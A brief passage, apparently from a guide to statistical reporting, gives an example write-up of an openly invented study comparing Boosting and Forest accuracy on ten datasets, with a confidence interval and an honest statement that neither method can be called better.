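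The researcher could report the invented study's main result like this: "Boosting had the highest mean accuracy on these ten datasets. It led Forest by 1.6 points (95% interval −1.0 to 4.2) and won on seven of the ten, so we can't tell which is better on average."
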